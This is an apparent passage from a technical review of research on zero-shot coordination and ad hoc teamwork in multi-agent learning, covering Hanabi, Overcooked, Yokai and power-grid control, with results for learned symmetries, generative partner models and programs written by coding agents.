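For Other-Play, someone has to list the symmetries in advance, and only relabellings that leave the rules intact qualify. Muglich and colleagues drop both requirements. Their expected return symmetries are transformations of actions and observations that turn every optimal self-play policy into another optimal one:

$$\Phi^{\mathrm{ER}} = \{\phi : \phi(\pi) \in \Pi_* \ \text{for all}\ \pi \in \Pi_*\}.$$

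Here $\Pi_*$ contains the best policies among those that occasionally try every action but favour the more valuable actions. Without this condition, a transformation could scramble behaviour in situations that optimal teams never reach and still count as a symmetry.

In a small example from the same work, two players earn the same total reward whether they both choose 0 or both choose 1, but they pass through different states. Swapping the actions changes the rules, so the original Other-Play would exclude the swap. Yet the swap turns one good convention into the other, which is the kind of difference found between training runs.

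For Hanabi, Muglich and colleagues trained six self-play policies and froze them. They then swapped two actions and trained a network to alter the observations until the frozen policies scored well again. They tried 64 random swaps, kept the 11 transformations that best preserved the score, and ran Other-Play with those in place of the colour shuffles. They repeated this procedure separately for each of the five agents tested. Agents trained with plain independent PPO (IPPO), a standard learning method, averaged 4.02 in cross-play. Other-Play with all 120 colour shuffles raised this to 8.61, and Other-Play with the 11 learned transformations raised it to 21.64. Self-play scores stayed close to 24 throughout.

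The gain in the cooking game Overcooked V2 was much less convincing. Average cross-play scores rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play scores fell from 162 to 28, so the gap closed mainly because the agents got worse at the task. The method also misses differences that relabelling actions and observations cannot express. In a game with two levers and two rounds, one team may learn to repeat its first choice and another to switch, and no such relabelling turns repeating into switching.

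A simpler remedy is to reward random behaviour during training. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that a large enough bonus leads every run to the same joint policy, at least if the agents store a separate set of probabilities for every history. With neural networks, a large bonus set a new record for Hanabi cross-play between seeds. In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) considered such scores near-perfect, leaving little room for further progress on Hanabi, and proposed the card game Yokai as a new test, building on a version by Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and Bulling (2025). Players take turns peeking at face-down cards and moving them until each colour forms a connected group. Apart from a few hint cards, they can communicate only through their moves, so placing two inspected cards side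 by side may suggest that their colours match.

### Programs that cooperate across sessions

Language models at first did badly even in much simpler games. In one game from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can switch on a light to signal to Bob without losing points, or give up 5 points to let him see the animal. The team gains 10 points if Bob guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean cat, GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and each model's written reasoning described its own reading as the usual or natural one. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy didn't help. GPT-5.2 had shown Bob the animal in about 75% of cases, but after being told this it did so in about 5%, and it switched on the light whether it saw a cat or a dog.

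*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, November 2026) reported far better results with newer models and a different procedure. A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files and running code. Each agent received the rules of a game and wrote a policy for it as a program. For up to two hours, the agent could run the program against itself, read the scores and revise the program. It had no internet access, no simulator source code and, outside one Hanabi condition, no advice on strategy. The language model took no part in the games that followed, so each policy was fixed, though it had a memory.

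Chirra and colleagues instructed each agent to avoid private conventions and to maximise its score with independently written partners. The agent could not measure that score, because its only feedback came from self-play. They ran six separate sessions per model, each with differently worded instructions, and paired the resulting programs, with 1,024 games per pairing.

In Overcooked V2, two cooks prepare dishes to order, but they can't both see the current recipe. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. In the "demonstration" layouts, the informed cook can reveal the recipe by starting to cook it. The "grounded" layouts have a button that displays the recipe but deducts 5 points, and in the "test-time" layouts the cooks have to work out signals as they play. The table compares programs written by GPT-6 Astra with ordinary self-play training and with the best of five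 other methods, one of which trains with a generative partner model.

| Layout | Self-play training: self-play / cross-play | Best other method: cross-play | GPT-6 Astra: self-play / cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 172 / 36 | 112 | 198 / 191 |
| Demonstration, wide | 195 / 40 | 62 | 213 / 211 |
| Grounded, simple | 154 / −55 | 46 | 138 / 137 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 / −12 | 83 | 152 / 150 |
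| Test-time, simple | 145 / −81 | 7 | 161 / 155 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 / −30 | 23 | 214 / 177 |

In both grounded layouts, the programs scored lower in self-play than the trained networks did, but lost almost nothing with a new partner.

Results in Yokai were similar. In the nine-card version with perfect memory, plain IPPO scored 7.5 in self-play and 1.6 in cross-play, while programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 7.5 and 7.3. When players had to remember the cards themselves, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 reached 6.9 in cross-play and those by GPT-6 Astra reached 6.5. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in that version, but over only 25 games, so the comparison is rough. Programs by different models also worked well together, and the best combination was GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1.

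#### Why the programs agree

Memorised solutions are unlikely to be the main reason. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six Overcooked V2 layouts or describe their coordination problems. On two layouts that Chirra and colleagues designed themselves, its programs scored 66 and 77 in cross-play, while IPPO scored 31 and 36. The Claude models that the researchers questioned did name all six, so familiarity may have helped those models more.

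The results depended partly on the stated goal. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead, the more capable models produced programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play, so a common origin doesn't guarantee compatible policies. The newer models and the chance to revise also contributed. GPT-6 Astra's single-pass programs already beat the strongest trained baseline in nine of ten environments, and revision raised cross-play above the first attempt in all 30 comparisons. Weaker models did much worse. In the simple test-time layout, programs by GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 54 in self-play and 8 in cross-play.

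Many of the programs also adjust to their partner during the game. In one written by GPT-6 Astra, the informed cook places a marker and records which ingredient its partner then adds to the pot. It reuses signals that worked and tries a different one if the partner does nothing. If the signal changes after cooking has begun, the partner's side of the program can treat this as a correction and put the unwanted dish aside.

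The remaining possibility is a shared prior, since models trained on similar text may find the same solutions obvious. Chirra and colleagues accept that such knowledge may help but didn't measure how much. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* reports a clearer case, in a tiny variant of Hanabi with two equally good codes. Programs from separate runs nearly always agreed on a code because they matched letters to numbers in alphabetical order (A with 1 and C with 2). In another variant, the best code was the reverse, so the same habit competed with it and lowered cross-play scores.

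### Agreeing with each other and joining a team

Every player in these pairings is a newcomer, as in the matching game when all five agents are replaced. Putting one program into a trained team would be more like replacing a single agent in that game.

Sriraman and colleagues define a convention as a set of policies that score well with one another. They find these sets by grouping similar rows of the cross-play matrix, which puts together policies that score similarly with the same partners. The sets can overlap, since an adaptive policy may work in several, much as a bilingual speaker can talk to both English and French speakers. Independently written programs could all belong to one set and a trained team to another, in which case a newcomer would work well with the team only if it also belonged to the team's set.

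Chirra and colleagues come closest to testing this in Hanabi, where they paired their programs with two kinds of outside partner. The bots from the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) learned from records of more than 147,000 games played by people. The Will-Hanabi bot is a community-written program that follows the H-group conventions, a published system used by human players. Under these conventions, for example, players normally discard their oldest unhinted card, and a hint about 5s can mean that a 5 in that position needs saving. Some coding agents received the basic level of the conventions in words.

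| Policy | Self-play | Cross-play between runs | With human-trained bots | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO with high randomness bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions supplied | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, conventions supplied | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
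| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

(Off-belief learning trains agents to interpret earlier moves as if the partner had made them at random. The IPPO agents are not the ones that Muglich and colleagues trained, whose cross-play score was 4.02, so cross-play scores from different experiments aren't directly comparable.)

The second row is the clearest evidence that agents can have one of the two abilities without the other. Those agents lost almost nothing when paired across seeds, but scored 11.64 with the human-trained bots and 4.41 with Will-Hanabi. Claude Fable 5.1's programs were less compatible with one another but did much better with Will-Hanabi, even without instructions. When given the conventions in words, they scored 20.25 with it, close to the 21.05 that two copies of Will-Hanabi score together. The same instructions did not improve their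 scores with the human-trained bots, presumably because the recorded players did not all follow those conventions.

A model can also know a convention without being able to program it. GPT-5.6 Luna's programs scored 13.82 in self-play without the conventions and 1.54 with them.

The last row comes from a hybrid method. Chirra and colleagues trained a network by self-play with a penalty for departing from the moves of GPT-6 Astra's program, so the program influenced which convention the network adopted, and the network learned to play it well. The network scored 21.97 with Will-Hanabi, which is higher than the bot's own self-play score. If we count this as replacing one of two Will-Hanabi bots, the new team did better than the original.

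Both outside partners follow conventions that come from people, and language models are trained on a lot of text about how people play. Chirra and colleagues don't report replacing one member of a jointly trained team with a language model, such as one of a pair of SAD agents for whom a white hint means "discard your first card". That code isn't written down anywhere and doesn't resemble any human habit. They also ran three- to five-player games with Will-Hanabi, but they don't state how many seats each side held, so we can't tell from those scores how losses change as more teammates are replaced.

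*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed a suitable procedure, in which the tested agent studies ten games by an established team and then takes one member's seat for a single game. This is repeated at least 1,000 times per team. The other players all come from the same team, so a clash among them can't explain a bad result.

The outcome would also depend on whether the remaining agents can adapt. Sriraman and colleagues trained agents with some partners that follow one fixed convention and others that can follow several. These agents learned to test whether a partner would switch to a better convention before settling for its current one. In three simple coordination tasks where some conventions earned higher rewards than others, they scored 10–50% higher than earlier methods with adaptive partners and up to 5% lower with fixed ones. In one of the tasks, they tried alternatives for three to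 six steps with a fixed partner, while most other agents adopted the partner's convention within one to three. Remaining agents that learned a single convention in self-play are likely to behave like fixed partners, so the newcomer would have to adjust. In Hanabi, three wrong plays during that adjustment end the game.

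## Overcooked with a generative model as the partner

Misunderstandings do less harm in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* than in Hanabi. They mostly waste time, so a mismatched team still scores something and can recover. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built this version for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) to study how self-play agents cope with human partners. In one test, they replaced an agent's usual partner with a model trained to imitate human play.

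Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. At every step, each cook moves in one of four directions, waits, or interacts with whatever it is facing. The cooks put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 steps, transfer it to a dish and carry the dish to the serving area, which earns the team 20 points. Both see the whole kitchen, so the only thing a cook doesn't know is what the other will do next. The five original kitchens, or layouts, make different demands:

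- In Cramped Room, the cooks easily collide because they share a tiny space.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others.
- In Coordination Ring, both cooks travel around a narrow loop and get in each other's way if they go in opposite directions.
- In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone.
- In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a central counter saves a long walk around it, but players don't always think of this.

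### A clone in the partner's seat

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing online and kept 12 to 17 recordings per layout. They split the recordings in half and fitted a clone to each half. One clone was a training partner, and the other, called the human proxy, stood in for a person in tests, so that no agent was tested with the same clone it had trained with.

Self-play agents scored far lower with the proxy than with each other, and so did agents from a small population that had trained together. Both kinds struggled to match even the training clone. A fourth agent, trained by reinforcement learning with the training clone as its partner, did much better with the proxy than the self-play and population agents.

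Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent with the proxy, and its score approximates the $J_1^*$ of the five-agent game. This pair scored less than a self-play pair because the proxy is a weaker player, and that difference is the loss from the substitute. The loss from mismatch is the difference between this pair's score and the much lower score of a self-play agent with the proxy. In one of the two seat assignments in Asymmetric Advantages, a mixed team beat the self-play pair, apparently because reinforcement learning had not produced a good policy for the role that the proxy took over.

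The mismatch came from the agents' habits in choosing pots and routes. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents only used the top pot. When a human partner filled the bottom pot instead, the agent kept waiting for soup. In Coordination Ring, the agents usually relied on traffic flowing in one direction for a given job, and they kept bumping into a person who came the other way until the person gave up. The clone-trained agent used both pots and often adapted to the person's route.

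Carroll and colleagues tried to check whether the clone helped only because it behaves more randomly than a self-play partner and so exposes the learner to more situations. They used a planner, which needs no training and can compute a plan from any situation, so unfamiliar input can't explain its failures. The planner worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, carried out its own first step and planned again. It still did badly with the proxy in both layouts where they could run it, largely because it planned for a partner that moved optimally and the proxy was much slower.

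#### The same agents with people

Sixty people then each played all five layouts with either a self-play agent, a population-trained agent or the clone-trained agent. The clone-trained agent scored higher than the other two in three layouts and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall lead over each was statistically significant. The researchers had excluded games in which people mostly watched or obstructed the agent. With those games included, the lead over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.06$).

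Carroll and colleagues suspect that results varied between layouts because the clones varied in quality. In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one position in Asymmetric Advantages, the clones played well, and the agent trained with them outscored even pairs of people. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clones played poorly, so the agent had learned to expect a partner unlike the one it was tested with.

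The advantage was also smaller than with the proxy, probably because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents kept to one route for delivering soup even when somebody was standing in it, and people learned to keep out of the way. The proxy never learns, so testing an agent with a fixed clone like it can overstate how badly the agent will do with a person.

### From one clone to a supply of partners

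A single clone provides only one partner, however many people contributed to the recordings. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* introduces Generative Agent Modeling for Multi-agent Adaptation (GAMMA), which instead learns a space of playing styles.

1. Collect recordings. These can be 100,000 games played by a population of trained agents, a few dozen games played by people, or both.
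2. Encode each recording. A network called the encoder reads a player's recorded game $\tau$ and outputs a probability distribution $q(z \mid \tau)$ over a latent variable $z$, a list of 16 numbers that stands for the player's style.
3. Decode the actions. A second network, the decoder, receives $z$ and everything that has happened so far in the game, and outputs a probability for each possible next action.
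4. Train both networks together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\Big[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{0..t-1})\Big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

5. Generate partners. At the start of each new game, draw a $z$ from the standard normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ and keep it until the game ends. The decoder with this $z$ is a complete policy $\mu_z$.
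6. Train a cooperating agent $\pi_C$ by reinforcement learning to maximise $\mathbb{E}_z[V(\pi_C, \mu_z)]$, its average score $V$ over all the partners drawn.

The first term of the objective in step 4 is high when the decoder gives high probability to the recorded player's actions. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises encodings that are far from the normal distribution, which makes a random draw in step 5 more likely to correspond to a sensible partner. The cooperating agent never receives $z$, but its network has a memory, so it can learn to recognise a partner's style from their actions and respond to it.

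The variant human-adaptive GAMMA fine-tunes a model of simulated players on a small number of human recordings. It then draws $z$ from a normal distribution centred on the average encoding of the human games, so that most training partners resemble people.

#### Tests with the proxy and with people

For each of three existing ways to build a population of training partners, GAMMA's developers first compared an agent trained directly with the population to one trained with partners sampled from GAMMA. With a human proxy as the partner, the GAMMA-trained agent did as well or better on all six layouts tested. The gains were largest in Counter Circuit and in a new layout, Multi-strategy Counter, where the cooks can make onion or tomato soup and one wrong ingredient may ruin the dish.

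The proxy is less useful for judging an agent trained with a clone, because the proxy is also a clone and the agent can exploit quirks that the two share. The developers therefore relied on a study in which 80 people played one-minute games in those two layouts.

| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit: direct / GAMMA | Multi-strategy Counter: direct / GAMMA |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agents at several stages of training (FCP) | 26 / 58 | 34 / 65 |
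| Agents selected for incompatible conventions (CoMeDi) | 57 / 72 | 27 / 35 |
| Agents rewarded for varied behaviour (MEP) | 76 / 81 | 64 / 88 |
| Human recordings (direct = a single clone) | 54 / 60 | 85 / 78 |
| MEP and human recordings (human-adaptive) | – / 91 | – / 93 |

GAMMA more than doubled the score for the weakest population in Counter Circuit and nearly doubled it in Multi-strategy Counter. Its gain over MEP in Counter Circuit was not significant. With human recordings alone, it scored lower than the single clone in Multi-strategy Counter, but that difference was not significant either.

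The human-adaptive version had the highest average score in both layouts. The developers report that it beat the strongest earlier methods by 60% and 43%, but based on the scores in the table, it led MEP by 20% and the single clone by 9%, and the 9% lead is not significant. The study therefore doesn't establish that a space of styles works better in the harder layout than one clone fitted to the right people.

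### How a generated partner can be wrong

A clone may mix habits that no single person mixes. Suppose half of the recorded people always walk clockwise around the ring and half always walk anticlockwise. A clone that sees only where the cooks are standing learns to pick each direction with probability 0.5 at every decision. It keeps to one direction for four decisions in a row only one time in eight, whereas the people always did. An agent that trains with this clone learns that a partner's direction doesn't help predict its next move.

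GAMMA can avoid this problem because $z$ stays the same for the whole game and can encode the direction. But if $\beta$ is too high, the encoder puts little information into $z$, and the samples become more alike.

#### Styles that the samples leave out

Rare styles are a different problem, because training weights each style by how often it is sampled. Suppose 98% of the generated partners have style A and 2% have style B. A specialist scores 100 with A and 0 with B, for an average of 98. A more flexible agent scores 95 with both. Training therefore selects the specialist. If half of the partners it meets after training have style B, the specialist's average drops to 50, while the flexible agent would still average 95.

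Write $p$ for the distribution of styles in training and $q$ for the distribution met later. If scores lie between 0 and $V_{\max}$, then for any fixed agent

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}[V] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}[V] \;\le\; V_{\max}\, \mathrm{TV}(p, q).$$

In the example, the total variation distance is 0.48 and the specialist loses 48 points, the most the inequality allows. The inequality also assumes that the decoder reproduces each style correctly. Drawing more samples from the same $p$ doesn't reduce the distance. The same limitation applies to training against a single language-model simulator, which a later section covers.

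CoMeDi scored low in Multi-strategy Counter because its training population left out a strategy that people could use. When one cook makes onion soup and the other makes tomato soup, they can leave the kitchen in a state they can't recover from. CoMeDi avoids populations in which that happens, so all its agents made onion soup. GAMMA learned from their games and never produced a partner that used tomatoes. The resulting agent scored only 35 with people, who were free to use tomatoes.

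#### Situations that the recordings leave out

A generated partner can also fail in situations its recordings don't contain. Carroll and colleagues found that their clones sometimes repeated one action forever, such as walking into each other, so they made a clone act at random after three steps in the same place. In the planning experiments, where clones always took their most probable action, a planner that relied on the training clone often got stuck in a loop with the proxy for the rest of the game and earned little or no reward.

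Reinforcement learning can make such errors worse, because the learner may come to depend on behaviour unique to the clone. Another problem is that in most layouts, agents that trained with a competent clone from the start let it do all the work and never learned to cook. Carroll and colleagues solved this by starting with self-play and gradually switching to the clone. They also suggest recording people playing with the current agent and refitting the clone to those games, which would add the situations missing from its data.

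Fine-tuning a whole generative model on a small dataset can hurt its agents' performance with people. Early tests of human-adaptive GAMMA used only 11 human recordings for Multi-strategy Counter. Agents scored 104 with people when the developers fine-tuned only the decoder, but 34 when they also fine-tuned the encoder, probably because the model overfitted. A higher $\beta$ largely fixed this in later experiments.

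Varied training partners therefore help only within the range they cover, and the agent has to train with them before the replacement. Most of the evidence also concerns pairs. GAMMA's developers expect extending their current method to larger teams to require exponentially more data.

### Recognising a partner during play

An agent may do better if it can work out what its partner is like while they play. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) gave their agent a record of its last five games with the current partner. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, takes this record and the current situation as input and picks an action. It learned by copying 36 agents, each trained as the best response to a partner with its own hidden preferences. For example, a partner might earn extra reward for standing still or lose points for picking up dishes.

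With unfamiliar partners of this kind, CooT averaged 57% of the best-response score across five layouts, compared with 44% for the best earlier method that trains one agent on a varied population. CooT's advantage was clearest in a version of Coordination Ring with several recipes, where it scored 46 points and the next best method scored 30. It had no advantage in the ordinary Coordination Ring (38 against 41) or in Asymmetric Advantages (129 against 134), where cooks can work more independently.

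The comparison with GAMMA is more limited. In the first game with a new partner, when CooT's record was still empty, CooT and GAMMA both scored about 30 points in Coordination Ring. In Counter Circuit, CooT scored 21 and GAMMA scored 10. Over the first ten games, CooT's average rose to 41 in Coordination Ring but only to 23 in Counter Circuit, so adaptation can't explain most of its lead there. The lead may instead come from CooT's training partners, which came from the same procedure as the test partners, while GAMMA used the partner models that its developers recommend.

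In a study of 36 people playing Coordination Ring, CooT averaged 63.5 points, compared with 53 for an agent trained with an MEP population, and half of the participants liked CooT best. The study did not include GAMMA. Wang, Chuang and colleagues also tested CooT on a football task in which one agent joins two unfamiliar attackers. CooT averaged 2.5 goals in 200 steps, while a clone of the best-response agents averaged 2.0.

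#### When the partner changes in the middle of a game

When its partner changed between games, CooT needed one to six games to reach its usual score with the new partner. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) aimed for adaptation within a single game. Their method, TALENTS, learns a space of styles much like GAMMA's and divides it into $K$ clusters. It then trains one agent that takes its current partner's cluster as an input.

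In use, the agent has to infer the cluster. It assigns a weight $w_c$ to each one, and after every partner action $a$ in situation $o$ it updates the weights:

$$w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, \frac{w_c\, p(a \mid z_c, o)^{\eta}}{\sum_{j} w_j\, p(a \mid z_j, o)^{\eta}} + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

Clusters that predicted the action well gain weight at a rate set by $\eta$. The last term gives a small share of the weight back to every cluster, so none is ruled out.

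The last term matters when the partner changes. Suppose there are two clusters, $\eta = 1$, and each action is four times as probable under the right cluster as under the wrong one. Without the last term ($\alpha = 0$), it takes another 1,200 steps to cancel the evidence from 1,200 steps with the first partner. With $\alpha = 0.01$, no weight can fall below 0.005, and the belief switches to the new partner's cluster after about four steps. Li and colleagues replaced the partner at step 1,200, halfway through a game. The version without the last term failed to update its belief and scored lower in the second half than the full method.

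They also compared TALENTS with GAMMA and with an agent trained directly on the underlying population. Their version of the game had two recipes, time limits and bonuses for speed, so the scores are much higher than those above. The table shows the results for a population of agents with different preferences, with twelve unfamiliar agents of the same type as test partners.

| Layout | TALENTS | GAMMA | Direct training |
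|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

In Ring, direct training did nearly as well as TALENTS. It had scored only 289 when trained with self-play agents from several stages of training, so training with partners that resembled the test partners closed almost the whole gap without any explicit inference about style.

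In Forced Coordination, direct training did better with all three populations that Li and colleagues tried. They attribute this to many generated partners being incompetent or uncooperative. A cook who can't serve alone earns almost no reward with such a partner and so learns little, and a rule that favoured difficult partners in training made this worse. More variety among training partners can therefore leave an agent less skilled at the task itself.

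TALENTS did better with people, scoring significantly higher than both alternatives in a study with 119 participants, although none of the agents had learned from human play.

### Partners that adapt in return

Unlike people, the partners in those simulations didn't change their habits in response to the agent. When two cooks both try to adapt, they can end up waiting for each other. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *NestRL*, using a version of Overcooked with three possible recipes, where both cooks have to contribute to the same one. They first wrote simple partners that always make the same recipe, then trained a second group to adapt to those partners. They froze this second group and trained the final agent with it. All of these partners are scripted or trained policies, so the results bear on generative partners only indirectly.

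The second group learned to wait, and committed to a recipe after its partner in 85.5% of games. The final agent learned to lead such partners, and committed first in 79.6% of games. Five comparison methods led in fewer than half of their games, and often deadlocked as a result.

Under their own training regimes, those methods succeeded in about 95% of games with fixed partners but only 35–56% with unfamiliar adaptive ones. After training with adaptive partners, they succeeded in 68–92%. Biswas and colleagues' agent reached 82%, and three of the others did at least as well, so most of the improvement came from the training partners rather than the agent's design. In a study with 25 people, the agent completed 79.6% of games, compared with 52.0% for PACE, an earlier adaptive method. Biswas and colleagues didn't include GAMMA in their main comparisons.

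By contrast, agents that had adapted to each other simultaneously succeeded in every game with their training partners but in only 18.75% of games with partners from other runs. Many pairs failed even when both agents had settled on the same recipe. Biswas and colleagues prove that training in stages prevents such private conventions if the first partners have none and a single policy can be a best response to every partner in the group. The second condition is demanding, and it does not hold in the earlier example of two agents that must fetch different objects.

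### A language model as the cook

A language model that joins a kitchen may recognise what its partner is doing and still fail to act on it. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, let a language model choose among skills such as washing or plating, each of which takes several steps. A separate calculation estimates which skill the partner is currently using. It starts from a prior belief $b_{t'}$ and multiplies in the probability of each observed action:

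$$b_t(\psi) \propto b_{t'}(\psi) \prod_{l=t'+1}^{t} \pi_{\text{low}}(a_l \mid \tau_l, \psi).$$

Here $\psi$ is a skill, and $\pi_{\text{low}}$ is the probability of an action given that skill. The partner's real action probabilities are unknown, so Goel and colleagues substitute those of their own agent, which works well only if the partner carries out skills much as the agent does. The language model must replan when the belief was stable and confident but the partner's latest actions are improbable under it.

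This agent was compared with ProAgent, an earlier language-model agent that has no such trigger. In the Open layout, both identified the partner's skill correctly about equally often (79% and 78%). Even when its estimate was right, ProAgent chose or continued an unsuitable skill 41% of the time, compared with 20% for the new agent. With partners that preferred plating and washing, the average score rose from 732 to 1,533. Replanning every ten steps scored a similar 1,490 but needed 43 new plans per game instead of two.

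Specialised training usually still worked better. Goel and colleagues tested nine combinations of layout and partner group, and their agent beat both GAMMA and TALENTS in only two, both in Open. In Ring, it averaged between 231 and 705 points depending on the partners and the language model, while GAMMA and TALENTS averaged between 649 and 1,237. The language models were GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, both older than the models that wrote the successful Overcooked V2 programs. In Forced Coordination, the agent never averaged more than 45 points, and tracking the partner helped little because the language model's plans were too weak.

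## Power-grid control with one, two or three of five agents replaced

In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) tested how a loss grows as more of a team's original members are replaced, which experiments with two cooks can't show. They took a team of five agents that control buildings on a power grid and replaced one, two or three of them with agents from another trained team. The score hardly changed until they replaced the third agent.

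### Five buildings on one connection

The task comes from *PowerGridworld* (Biagioni, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), an open-source simulator of electricity networks. Each agent controls one building's heating and cooling, solar panels and battery. All the buildings connect to the grid at the same point, called a bus. Solar output suddenly drops while demand is high. If each agent then considers only its own building, the voltage at the bus may fall below the permitted limit, so the agents have to coordinate to keep it above that limit.

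With $n$ buildings, agent $i$ receives

$$r^i = r^i_{\text{own}} - \frac{\lambda}{n}\Big[\max(0,\, v - v_{\max}) + \max(0,\, v_{\min} - v)\Big].$$

The first term penalises uncomfortable temperatures and energy use in the agent's own building. The second is a penalty, shared equally by all agents, for letting the bus voltage $v$ leave its limits. $\lambda$ is a large number. The agents therefore share only part of their reward, unlike the teams in the earlier sections. Biagioni and colleagues used three buildings in their example.

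Fujimoto and colleagues trained five agents with PPO, each with its own policy. The networks had no memory, so an agent could react to its current observation but couldn't use earlier steps to work out what kind of teammates it had. They then trained another group of five the same way from a different random seed, which reached a similar score, and used agents from this group as the trained substitutes. In a second set of tests, the substitutes were untrained agents.

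### Comparison with a team that never changed

In each test, the original team ran for a series of episodes, and the switch came at the halfway point. A control team of the same agents ran for the whole series without a switch. Fujimoto and colleagues compared the two with difference-in-differences, a method that economists use to estimate the effect of an intervention. If $X^1$ is the score of the switched team and $X^0$ that of the control team, the estimated effect is

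$$\big(\bar X^1_{\text{after}} - \bar X^1_{\text{before}}\big) - \big(\bar X^0_{\text{after}} - \bar X^0_{\text{before}}\big).$$

Suppose the switched team's average falls from 100 to 70, while the control team's falls from 100 to 95 because the later episodes are harder. The switch then accounts for 25 of the 30 lost points. With real-world data, this calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the intervention. In a deterministic simulator, that assumption holds automatically. Two runs with the same agents and random seed are identical until the switch, so the "before" averages cancel, leaving only the difference afterwards.

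The results are plotted in three ways. The raw plot shows the scores over time, the pointwise plot shows the difference from the control team in each episode, and the cumulative plot adds up those differences. If a switch lowers the score by 2 points in every episode, the pointwise line stays at −2 while the cumulative line reaches −100 after 50 episodes. The slope of the cumulative line shows the loss per episode, so the line can keep falling even when the team isn't getting worse.

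Fujimoto and colleagues trained each of the two groups once, then repeated each evaluation with ten random seeds. The repeats show how stable the result is for those two groups. Cross-play scores in Hanabi varied a lot between pairs of training runs, so another outside group might have given a different result.

### Little loss until the third substitute

Replacing one or two of the five agents with agents from the outside group affected the score only slightly, but replacing three lowered it sharply. A single untrained agent lowered it much more than three trained outsiders did. Fujimoto and colleagues plot these effects but give no numbers for them in the text. They also ran a version in which switches happened at random, and describe its results as complementary.

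Few other experiments could have revealed this pattern. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* also varies the number of unfamiliar teammates, but it draws that number at random for each episode and averages the results, so its main scores don't show how many unfamiliar teammates it takes before losses begin.

The result looks like the majority version of the five-agent game, and Fujimoto and colleagues also describe it as replacing a majority. But with five agents, nobody can tell whether the loss starts at a majority or at three agents regardless of team size. The task has no vote, but it does have a threshold, because the voltage penalty is zero while the voltage stays within its limits. A team with some margin inside those limits can take a few unhelpful actions without a shared penalty.

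A hypothetical example shows how this could produce a sudden loss. Suppose the voltage stays within its limits if at least one battery discharges when solar output drops. In the original group, buildings 1, 2 and 3 discharge their batteries, and in the outside group, buildings 4 and 5 do. If outsiders take over buildings 1 and 2, building 3 still supports the voltage. If a third outsider takes over building 3, no battery discharges, the voltage leaves its limits, and every building receives the penalty. A fourth outsider, in building 4, would discharge its battery and bring the voltage back within its limits.

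In this example, which buildings the outsiders take over matters as much as how many. If the three outsiders had taken over buildings 3, 4 and 5, four batteries would have discharged and the team would have incurred no penalty. Fujimoto and colleagues report results by number of agents replaced and do not compare different choices of buildings.

The experiments didn't include four or five replacements. With all five replaced, the team would be the outside group, which scores about as well as the original. If each outsider controls the building it trained on, the loss must shrink again somewhere between three and five replacements, as it does in the matching version of the game.

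The earlier bound on the shift in occupancy wouldn't have predicted these results, because the agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99. At that value, the bound is uninformative unless a replacement acts almost exactly like the agent it replaced.

### How much of the loss comes from mismatch

The outside group's score also helps to split the loss. Suppose the two remaining agents could adapt to the three outsiders. One option would be to act exactly as the outside group's own members did in those two buildings. The team would then be identical to the outside group and earn its score, $J_5$. The best score that the remaining agents could reach, $J_3^*$, is therefore at least $J_5$, and the loss from the substitutes satisfies

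$$J_0 - J_3^* \;\le\; J_0 - J_5 \;\approx\; 0.$$

Nearly all of the drop with three outsiders is therefore loss from mismatch, again assuming that each outsider controls the building it trained on or that the buildings are interchangeable.

The result with a single untrained agent is harder to interpret. The agent runs its own building badly, and the resulting discomfort and wasted energy lower the group's score even if no other building is affected. Its behaviour may also be erratic. In this training setup, the standard deviation of a policy's actions starts at 1.0 and falls to as little as 0.1 during training. If the untrained agent kept the starting value, its actions were up to ten times as spread out as a trained agent's.

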